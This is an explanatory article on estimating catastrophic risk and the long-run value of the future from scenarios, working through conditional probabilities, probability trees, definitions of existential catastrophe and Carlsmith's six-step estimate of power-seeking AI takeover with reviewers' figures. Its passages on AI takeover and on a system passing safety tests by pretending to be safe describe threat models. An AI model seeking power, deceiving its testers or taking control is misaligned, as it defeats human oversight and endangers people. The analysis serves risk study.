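# Combining scenario probabilities into estimates of catastrophic risk and the long-run value of the future

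## Background: scenarios, conditional probabilities and the two totals

To estimate a large risk through scenarios, analysts describe several ways events could unfold, give each a probability, judge how each would turn out, and combine the numbers into a total. They apply this method to pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually want one of two totals. *Acute risk* is the probability that a catastrophe of a stated size happens within a stated period. *Long-run value* is the expected value of the whole future, with each possible future weighted by its probability. Because both totals can be calculated from the same list of scenarios, analysts may be inclined to use one as a substitute for the other.

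### Why estimate by parts

Scientists can estimate the yearly probability of some hazards without scenarios. Asteroids, for example, have struck the Earth often enough to give a rough interval between impacts. There is no such record for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to count the cases if it had. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 published figures for 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the figure rested at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Data are scarce for smaller harms too, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that few exist on realised harms directly traceable to AI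 systems.

When a catastrophe has no clear precedent, its risk can be estimated from events that could lead to it and have happened before. No pandemic is known for certain to have started from an experiment that made influenza more transmissible, but laboratory workers have caught infections and biosecurity has failed. Beard and colleagues describe how several analysts have used these two kinds of event to estimate the risk of such a pandemic.

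Nuclear engineers used the same approach in the 1970s. The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. A reactor has thousands of safety components, and Rasmussen proposed calculating probabilities for the many chains of component failure and then aggregating them (Nuclear News, 2021). The resulting Reactor Safety Study (1975) was the first large-scale use of fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and of event trees, which start from an initial fault and branch forward to the possible outcomes.

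Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take inspiration from that study but doubt that its methods carry over to AI without heavy adaptation. Classical reactor analysis assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail in advance, but nobody has such a list for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings. Jackson and colleagues also observe that writers on AI catastrophe have become good at developing scenarios but have few methods for assigning them probabilities.

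Estimating by parts also helps people find where they disagree. If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another at 30%, they have little to discuss until they split the question. They may then find that they disagree only about whether a particular safeguard would hold. Murray and colleagues count this among the main benefits of using numbers, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the same reason for attaching credences to the six premises of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) instead of writing "significant risk". Splitting the question also keeps people from treating strong evidence for one part as evidence for the rest. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that evidence that an AI system could cause severe disruption does not settle whether the disruption would spread, whether people could stop it, or whether they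 could recover.

Some researchers now use the parts to find out which disagreements matter most. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent forecasting record. The interviews produced 75 questions about intermediate events. The answers to these questions would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk.

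None of this guarantees agreement. Two of the influenza analyses that Beard and colleagues discuss used the same simple model of the same risk, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Because the model was the same, the difference must have come from the inputs, which makes its source easier to find.

### The vocabulary

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. For example, someone who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly less likely than not might have a credence of 0.4. A credence differs from a frequency, such as the share of past December days on which it rained, though a sensible forecaster will use frequencies to inform their credences. Nearly every probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is a credence. Credences and frequencies follow the same arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations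 of Probability* (2002), the standard axioms put every probability between 0 and 1, give the set of all possibilities a probability of 1, and let us add the probabilities of events that cannot both happen. We can use these axioms to calculate new probabilities from ones we already have, but they offer almost no guidance on how to choose the initial ones. A forecaster who starts with poor guesses can therefore combine them correctly and still get a poor estimate.

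The *conditional probability* of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6, but given that it lands on an odd number, the probability of a 1 is 1/3. Rearranging the formula gives the multiplication rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). The probability of rolling an odd number that is also a 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Multiplying 1/2 by the unconditional 1/6 would give 1/12, half the correct figure. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the rule holds whether or not A and B influence each other when they multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that permanent loss accompanies it.

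Forecasts that begin "suppose that..." are conditional in this sense. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each of a range of AI risks would be over five years under two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as before, and in the second, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Turning these estimates into an unconditional forecast would require a probability for each scenario.

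Scenarios are *mutually exclusive* if no two of them can both happen, and *exhaustive* if at least one of them must. The six results of a die roll are both. The results "even" and "less than 4" are not exclusive, because a 2 fits both, and not exhaustive, because a 5 fits neither. When scenarios are exclusive and exhaustive, their probabilities sum to 1, and the probability of any outcome is the sum of each scenario's probability times the outcome's probability in that scenario. For example, a commuter who takes the train on 80% of days and the bus on the rest, and is late on 10% of train days and 30% of bus days, is late on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 14% of all days.

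Real scenarios usually overlap. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks into deliberate misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and slow effects on society as a whole, and expect most actual cases to mix them. A forecaster who wants mutually exclusive scenarios has to define them that way, for instance by classifying each course of events by whichever disaster comes first. To make the list exhaustive, the forecaster usually has to add a "none of the above" category.

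A *probability tree* draws the same reasoning as branches. Each fork divides what has happened so far into exclusive and exhaustive possibilities, each branch carries a probability conditional on the path leading to it, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of its end. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a small example. Transformative AI, roughly AI that reshapes the whole economy, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes control from humans with probability p₂. If it takes control, its goals conflict with human interests with probability p₃. If they do not, people may still be unable to correct it, with probability p₄. Two paths end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, and since no history can follow both, their probabilities add:

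p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every p is one half, purely to show the arithmetic, the two paths to doom have probabilities 1/8 and 1/16, so p(doom) is 3/16, or about 19%. The benign outcomes have probabilities 1/2 (no transformative AI), 1/4 (AI without takeover) and 1/16 (takeover by an AI that is both well-meaning and correctable). These five probabilities sum to 1, which is a useful check on any tree.

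*Expected value* is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, so a ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of £50 has an expected value of 50 pence. Engineers use the same calculation for damage. In TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk*, the expected damage from a single scenario is its probability times its consequence, in euros per year if the probability is yearly and the consequence is in euros. The page also gives a broader definition from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), in which a risk is a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Because this definition keeps the full list, an analyst can summarise it in more than one way.

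Everyday usage blurs the distinction between acute risk and long-run value. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of the word "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and the product of its probability and its consequence. Acute risk is a risk in the first sense. Long-run value is closer to the second, except that it counts good outcomes as well as bad ones.

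### One table, two totals

The numbers below are invented. They apply to four mutually exclusive and exhaustive scenarios for the period to 2100. In the first, AI systems take control from humans. In the second, people cause a global catastrophe, for example with an engineered pandemic. In the third, bad institutions or values become close to permanent without any great disaster, as under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can remove. The fourth covers all other outcomes, in which the major choices are still open in 2100.

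A mass-death event here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, though other thresholds are also in use. Value runs from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best feasible future. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses a similar scale. Each value is an average over what might follow, so the 0.05 for takeover covers both cases in which everyone dies and cases in which people live on under the machines.

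| Scenario | Probability | Chance of a mass-death event | Value of the future afterwards | Contribution to acute risk | Contribution to long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Human-caused catastrophe | 5% | 100% | 0.2 | 5% | 0.010 |
| Lasting bad lock-in | 15% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Open future | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.350 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **10%** | **0.38** |

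To estimate acute risk, we multiply each probability by the chance of mass death beside it and add the results, which gives 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. To estimate long-run value, we multiply the same probabilities by the values, which gives 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.38. The open future contributes more than nine tenths of the long-run value and none of the acute risk.

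Now suppose the forecaster becomes more pessimistic about dictatorships and moves ten percentage points from the open future to lock-in. Acute risk stays at 10%, because neither scenario involves mass death. Long-run value drops by 0.10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.04, to 0.34, because ten points have moved from a scenario worth 0.5 to one worth 0.1.

Acute risk can also change while long-run value stays the same. If the forecaster becomes certain that a takeover would kill at least a tenth of humanity, acute risk rises from 10% to 15%. Long-run value doesn't change as long as the future after a takeover still has an average value of 0.05. That would be a reasonable view for someone who thinks the loss of control does nearly all the long-term damage, however many people survive.

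The two totals use the same scenarios but weight them differently, so neither can be calculated from the other. If the takeover and catastrophe rows stay as they are, acute risk is fixed at 10%, but the remaining 85% can be divided between lock-in and the open future in any proportion. Long-run value can then fall anywhere from 0.10, if all of the 85% goes to lock-in, to 0.44, if all of it goes to the open future. Two forecasters could therefore agree exactly about the chance of mass death this century and still differ more than fourfold about how good the future is likely to be.

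Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar separation for existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. They treat a catastrophe's immediate severity and its effect on humanity's prospects as different questions, and write the probability of a permanent loss as the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe times the probability of permanent loss given that catastrophe. The second is the probability of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe, for example through a gradual surrender of human control. Lock-in, as listed in the table, belongs to the second term. An analyst who tracks only disasters in effect sets that term to zero, and should have a reason for doing so.

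Calculating totals like these from their inputs takes four operations, each of which depends on an assumption. Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps is valid when each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Adding probabilities across routes to a catastrophe is valid when no two routes can both occur, or when the analyst subtracts the overlap. Averaging over uncertain inputs or disagreeing forecasters assumes that the weights reflect how credible each figure is. If the averages are then multiplied, it also assumes that the inputs do not tend to be high or low together. Weighting futures by their value assumes that all of them can be measured on a single scale, where a gain of 0.1 is the same increase in value near the bottom as near the top.

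## What counts as a catastrophe and how a future is scored

Two forecasters can carry out all four operations correctly and still reach totals that are not comparable, because they counted different outcomes. Even for a single forecaster, the probability that AI systems take control, the probability that most people die, and the probability that humanity permanently damages its prospects can differ severalfold.

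### One forecaster's numbers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, published a list of his estimates in 2023 after people misinterpreted figures he had given on a podcast. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15 points for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by systems that those AIs build. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same ten years.

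These figures overlap. To see how, we can split them into mutually exclusive parts:

| What happens | Probability | Takeover | Most humans die | Future irreversibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Takeover, but most humans survive the ten years | 11% | 11% | – | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% | – | 9% | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is damaged | 15% | – | – | 15% |
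| None of these | 54% | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **100%** | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

The probability of "takeover or mass death" is 31%. Adding 22% and 20% gives 42%, which counts the first row twice. The 15% in the fourth row covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo.

The table simplifies Christiano's beliefs. He set no strict time limit on takeover, though he thought almost all the probability fell within the ten years. He also counted the whole 9% as irreversible damage, and later said he had been imprecise in treating the death of most humans as nearly the same as extinction. If civilisation recovered in half of those cases, the 46% would fall to 41.5%. He warned that his answer to the same question might be 33% one day and 66% another. He also assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. Without any such effort, he would raise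 the 15% for human-built systems to about 50%.

A headline can lose these distinctions. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted Christiano as giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The headline gave only the top of the range and called the outcome an "apocalypse", which many readers would take to mean extinction.

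Comparing estimates of different outcomes can also exaggerate disagreement. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Christiano's 46% is almost eighteen times as high, but his 22% for takeover, which is the closer match, is only about eight times as high. The reply gives roughly another 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Definitions also matter outside AI. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe.

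### Four ways to define an existential catastrophe

Irreversible damage to the future is the hardest of Christiano's three outcomes to define. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares definitions based on extinction, actual loss of value, expected loss of value, and loss of potential.

**Extinction.** Greaves arrives at a definition of this catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The extinction has to be premature because humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. The definition isn't limited to humanity because it would not be a loss in itself if our descendants evolved into another species. This definition is fairly clear, but it can pick out the wrong event as the catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime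 that nobody can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents agriculture for decades and kills everyone. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime had already caused most of the harm.

**Value lost in fact.** We could instead count any event that in fact reduces the value of humanity's future by a large fraction. This definition includes the regime, but it also includes some very ordinary events. If you help somebody cross the road, you slightly change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship a century later, your help counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this strange but not obviously a reason to reject the definition, since nobody could have predicted the dictatorship and staying at home might have been just as disastrous. The definition is also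 hard to apply in practice, because people living under a dictatorship could not be sure that the regime would never fall, and so could not be sure that a catastrophe had happened.

**Expected value lost.** If we use expected value, we do not have to wait to find out. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than some large fraction, α, of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that fraction against immediate, painless extinction:

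(expected value before − expected value given the event) / (expected value before − value if humanity went extinct at once) > α.

She suggests that α could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

The phrase "given the event" is hard to interpret. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent, while its subjects still have good reason to hope for its overthrow. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it is permanent, and that the future is worth 0.5 if it falls and 0 if it does not. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If they later find proof that the dictatorship is permanent, the expected value given that discovery is 0. The discovery itself therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, even though intuitively the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over.

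Carlsmith points out a starker version of this problem. If a catastrophe is defined by a loss of subjective expected value, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe. For example, if value is proportional to the resources we can reach, and we learn that there are only a hundredth as many as we believed, the expected value of the future falls by 99%. But the universe has not changed, and nobody could have prevented the loss. A forecaster who applied this definition literally would have to include the chance of such a discovery in their estimate of existential risk.

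Greaves avoids this result by using *counterfactual imaging* instead of ordinary conditional probability. Roughly, we consider what the event would cause and ignore what it would only reveal. Finding the proof does not make the dictatorship permanent, so the probability of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 0.45. Likewise, an astronomer's discovery does not shrink the universe. Objective probabilities, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer, would have a similar effect, because the dictatorship was already very likely to last before anyone found out. Probability trees use ordinary conditional probabilities, so a forecaster who includes a branch such as "we discover that the regime is permanent" must avoid treating the discovery as the cause of the loss.

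**Lost potential.** The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of the destruction of humanity's potential. If "potential" means the best future still possible, very little can destroy it. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, which does not reduce potential in this sense because the best future is still possible. Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. But we worry about a permanent dictatorship because we do not expect it to follow anything like that policy. Greaves concludes that the most sensible reading of "potential" makes it equivalent to expected value.

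If an existential catastrophe is defined by the loss of expected value, one course of events can include more than one. Suppose the future is worth 0 under a permanent dictatorship and 0.5 otherwise. If dictators take over but there is still a 1% chance of escape, expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.005. If that chance later disappears, expected value falls to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count both events as existential catastrophes, because each destroys most of the expected value that remained. But the first loss is 99 times as large as the second, so the probability of an existential catastrophe is a poor guide to how much value we should expect to lose.

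Greaves's preferred definition combines expected value and imaging with a requirement that the loss be permanent. This requirement excludes a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal.

### Four test cases

The invented scenarios in the previous section gave the future an expected value of 0.38. The table below starts from that figure for each of four events, and the values that follow are also invented. "Acute" again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

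| Event | Value of the future afterwards | Expected value lost | Acute? | Existential if α = 50%? | Existential if α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse followed by recovery | 0.36 | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| Bloodless, permanent AI takeover | 0.05 | 87% | No | Yes | No |
| Comfortable dictatorship that never ends | 0.25 | 34% | No | No | No |

Extinction is both acute and existential if no other civilisation takes our place. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, nonhuman life would more likely than not eventually develop a civilisation. If so, human extinction might destroy less of the future's value than the table assumes.

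A collapse followed by recovery is acute but not existential. However, we only know about the recovery in hindsight. If the survivors had a one-in-ten chance of recovering, and the future was worth nothing otherwise, the expected value just after the collapse would be 0.036. That is a loss of just over 90%, so the collapse would have been an existential catastrophe when it happened if we define one by expected value, without requiring the loss to be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large gain in expected value, such as one from an unlikely recovery, an "existential eucatastrophe".

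The definition of an acute catastrophe also needs a minimum size. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Because "affects" can include losing a job, their category covers mass unemployment that destabilises economies. A forecaster who counted only deaths towards the 10% would give a lower probability of catastrophe.

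The bloodless takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, but not as an acute catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) includes a similar example, in which a misaligned AI creates a future of almost no value but conserves humans, as we have conserved giant pandas. Whether a takeover is existential depends on what the AI does with its power. Carlsmith notes that someone who expected AI systems to create a good future would think their takeover much less bad, though he doubts that intelligent systems would all come to share the right goals. Greaves allows that even a non-sentient AI could avert an existential catastrophe by creating large numbers of beings with good lives.

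The comfortable dictatorship is neither acute nor existential, because it keeps about two thirds of the expected value. If its value were 0.15 instead of 0.25, it would lose more than 50% of the expected value and count as existential. Forethought argues that a stable dictatorship could fall almost anywhere between the worst and best possible futures, depending on what the dictator wanted.

Losses below the threshold can matter more than existential risks. In another of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 1, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 0.99, and accepting it gives 0.95. Someone who only wanted to minimise existential risk would accept it anyway.

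The threshold α also affects the totals. In the earlier table, takeover and lasting bad lock-in each destroy more than half of the expected value, so existential risk is 10% + 15% = 25%, compared with an acute risk of 10%. The human-caused catastrophe destroys 47%. If we lowered α from 50% to 45%, it would count too, and existential risk would rise to 30% even though our forecast stayed the same.

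### Setting the scale of value

We can assign futures values such as 0.05 and 0.25 using the scale in *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future has a value of 0.25 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 25% chance of the best feasible future and a 75% chance of extinction. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

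Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5 and "near-best" if it scores at least 0.9, but a gain of 0.1 is worth the same whether or not it crosses one of these thresholds.

The scale can imply that we should risk extinction rather than accept a future that seems wonderful. If that future has a value below 0.5, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Even if the near-best future is worth only 0.9, the gamble has an expected value of 0.54. Many people would refuse the gamble. If they still refuse after thinking it over, they should either give the wonderful future a higher value or reject this way of measuring value.

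Moorhouse and MacAskill set the top of the scale at the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well we think things could go. The top therefore depends on the forecaster's expectations. Two forecasters might agree about how good every future would be but disagree about whether humanity could settle the galaxy. The one who thinks it could will have a much higher top, and so will give the same happy, Earth-bound civilisation a much lower value. But as *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be far better than the world today.

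**The zero.** Forethought notes that, for someone who maximises expected value, value is unique only up to a *positive affine transformation*. This means we can multiply every value by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing which choices are better. Temperature scales work the same way. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 15°C in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

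Suppose we move the zero from extinction to the lasting bad lock-in, and keep the best feasible future at 1. Each new value is (old value − 0.1) / 0.9:

| Future | Zero at extinction | Zero at lasting bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | −0.11 |
| AI takeover | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Lasting bad lock-in | 0.10 | 0 |
| Human-caused catastrophe | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Open future | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 |
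| **Long-run value** | **0.38** | **0.31** |

The open future is worth 2.5 times as much as the future after a human-caused catastrophe on the old scale, and 4 times as much on the new one. This ratio depends on the choice of scale, so we can't learn anything about the futures from it. But on both scales, the gap in value between those two futures is three times the gap between the catastrophe and the lock-in. Greaves's definition also gives the same answers on both scales, because the fraction of expected value lost is a ratio of two differences.

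Moving the zero can make it wrong to calculate expected value by multiplying the chance of survival by the value of survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is worth 0.5 if it does. With extinction at 0, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. On the new scale, 0.8 × 0.44 gives about 0.36, but the correct answer is 0.33, because the 20% chance of extinction now contributes a negative value. The shortcut works only if extinction is worth 0, or close enough to 0 for the error not to matter, as Forethought's model of Surviving and Flourishing assumes.

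The zero point can also move because we learn something about the world. Forethought defines the value of the future as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe. If aliens would otherwise have used some of the same resources, part of what we achieve replaces what they would have achieved. In Forethought's simplified calculation, this subtracts the same amount from the values of the expected future and the best feasible one. If these were worth 0.10 and 1, and we subtract 0.025 from each, the expected future falls from 10% of the best to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%.

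The possibility of aliens also affects how we should score an AI takeover. An AI that filled space with worthless structures could displace aliens who would have done something good, which would make the takeover much worse than extinction. Forethought therefore suggests resetting the scale so that such a takeover has a value of zero when comparing work to prevent it with work to improve futures in which humanity survives.

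## Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps

Once forecasters have decided which outcome to count, they can list the events that would have to happen first, give each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. Most disputes about the method are about how well people can imagine that the earlier events have already happened.

### The chain rule

The multiplication rule for two events extends to a chain of any length. For three events it is

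P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

To see why, replace each conditional probability with the fraction that defines it:

P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)].

P(A) cancels, then P(A and B) cancels, leaving P(A and B and C). This proof doesn't require the events to be independent, so the rule holds however strongly they affect one another. Independence only makes the inputs easier to find, because P(B|A) then equals P(B).

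Multiplying unconditional probabilities can give the wrong answer when the events are not independent. Suppose a town lies behind three flood barriers and floods only if all three fail. The same contractor built all of them, and there is a 50% chance that the work was shoddy. In a severe storm, each barrier has a 90% chance of failing if the work was shoddy and a 10% chance if it was sound. Given the quality of the work, the barriers fail independently of one another.

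Before the storm, each barrier has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying 50% by itself three times gives 12.5%. But if the first barrier fails, the contractor's work was probably shoddy, so we should expect the others to fail too:

| Event | Probability, ignoring earlier failures | Chance that the work was shoddy, given earlier failures | Probability, given earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
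| First barrier fails | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second barrier fails | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Third barrier fails | 50% | 99% | 89% |
| **All three fail** | **12.5%** | | **36.5%** |

The correct answer is almost three times as high. We can check it without the chain rule. All three barriers fail with probability 0.9³ = 72.9% if the work was shoddy and 0.1³ = 0.1% if it was sound, and the average of these is 36.5%. The failures are correlated because they share an unseen cause, the quality of the work, even though no barrier causes another to fail.

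Ignoring dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose two barriers each fail in half of all storms. When the first fails, engineers usually reinforce the second in time, so it fails in only 20% of those storms. Both barriers then fail in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of storms, while multiplying the unconditional probabilities would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is a well-known example of a chain. He estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from humanity against its wishes, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Each credence below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

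| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
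| 4. Damage | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He based the 65% for feasibility on his own view of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He did not defend the number in the report, and invited readers to substitute their own. He thought strong incentives were likely because many valuable tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world, and because developers might produce these abilities without aiming for them. He left 20% for the possibility that people could do the same tasks with collections of narrow, specialised systems.

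He found the alignment step harder to judge. Developers select AI systems for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, so he expected it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would not seek power in any situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot, and tests would probably expose many problems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it had a fairly specific set of motives and nobody caught it.

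Carlsmith wrote that the probability of the damage step goes up a lot if steps 2 and 3 are true, because then people are probably building systems that would seek power if deployed, and at least some are tempted to deploy them. He expected smaller failures to give warning, and companies to have good reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he still settled on 65%, because he expected the least responsible developers to go ahead and the others to feel pressure to follow.

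A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from the end of human control. He therefore gave only a 40% chance that the problem would grow until humans lost control, though he thought a world that had already suffered that much damage would be in serious trouble. He said he had not thought much about the 95% for the last step.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called it a lower bound on his estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or accidentally deploy one that did not look attractive. A system that fell short of the abilities in step 1 might also seek power. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for these cases. He left out catastrophes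 that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

The 5% is a lower bound only if the six credences are right, and he was not confident in them. His low and high values for them gave totals from about 1% to 40%. He suspected that specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and that his friends and colleagues were unusually worried about AI. He tried to allow for both when choosing his numbers. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

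To check whether the number of steps had affected the result, he also wrote a version with only three. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to the alignment step and 20% to a disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe, for a total of 4.6%. The alignment figure is lower than the original 40% because the short version does not assume strong incentives, and he thought a dangerous system was less likely to look attractive to deploy without them. Dropping a requirement cannot make the catastrophe less likely, so the three-step total should be at least as high as the six-step one. It is half a percentage point lower, an inconsistency of the size to expect when multiplying round numbers.

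He also reworded both versions so that each step described something going well. In the short one, there is a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems, a 65% chance that alignment is not the problem if they can, and an 80% chance that humanity avoids disaster if it is. Any one of these is enough for safety, so we can't multiply the three numbers, which would give 18%. We have to add up the different ways of staying safe:

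0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 95%.

A reader who finds 5% reasonable for catastrophe may be less comfortable claiming 95% confidence that it won't happen. The two claims are equivalent, so the discomfort is a reason to look at the inputs again. Carlsmith found the exercise somewhat helpful, but admitted that it was a weak check because he was by then so used to thinking in terms of his six steps.

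### What the reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities, though some did not give one for every step. They did not have to calculate their overall probability from the steps, so the table shows both the product of each reviewer's step probabilities and the overall probability they stated.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasibility | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment | 4. Damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
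|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for steps 4–6 together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith (2021)* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
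| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% (without step 6) | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | unclear | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
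| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

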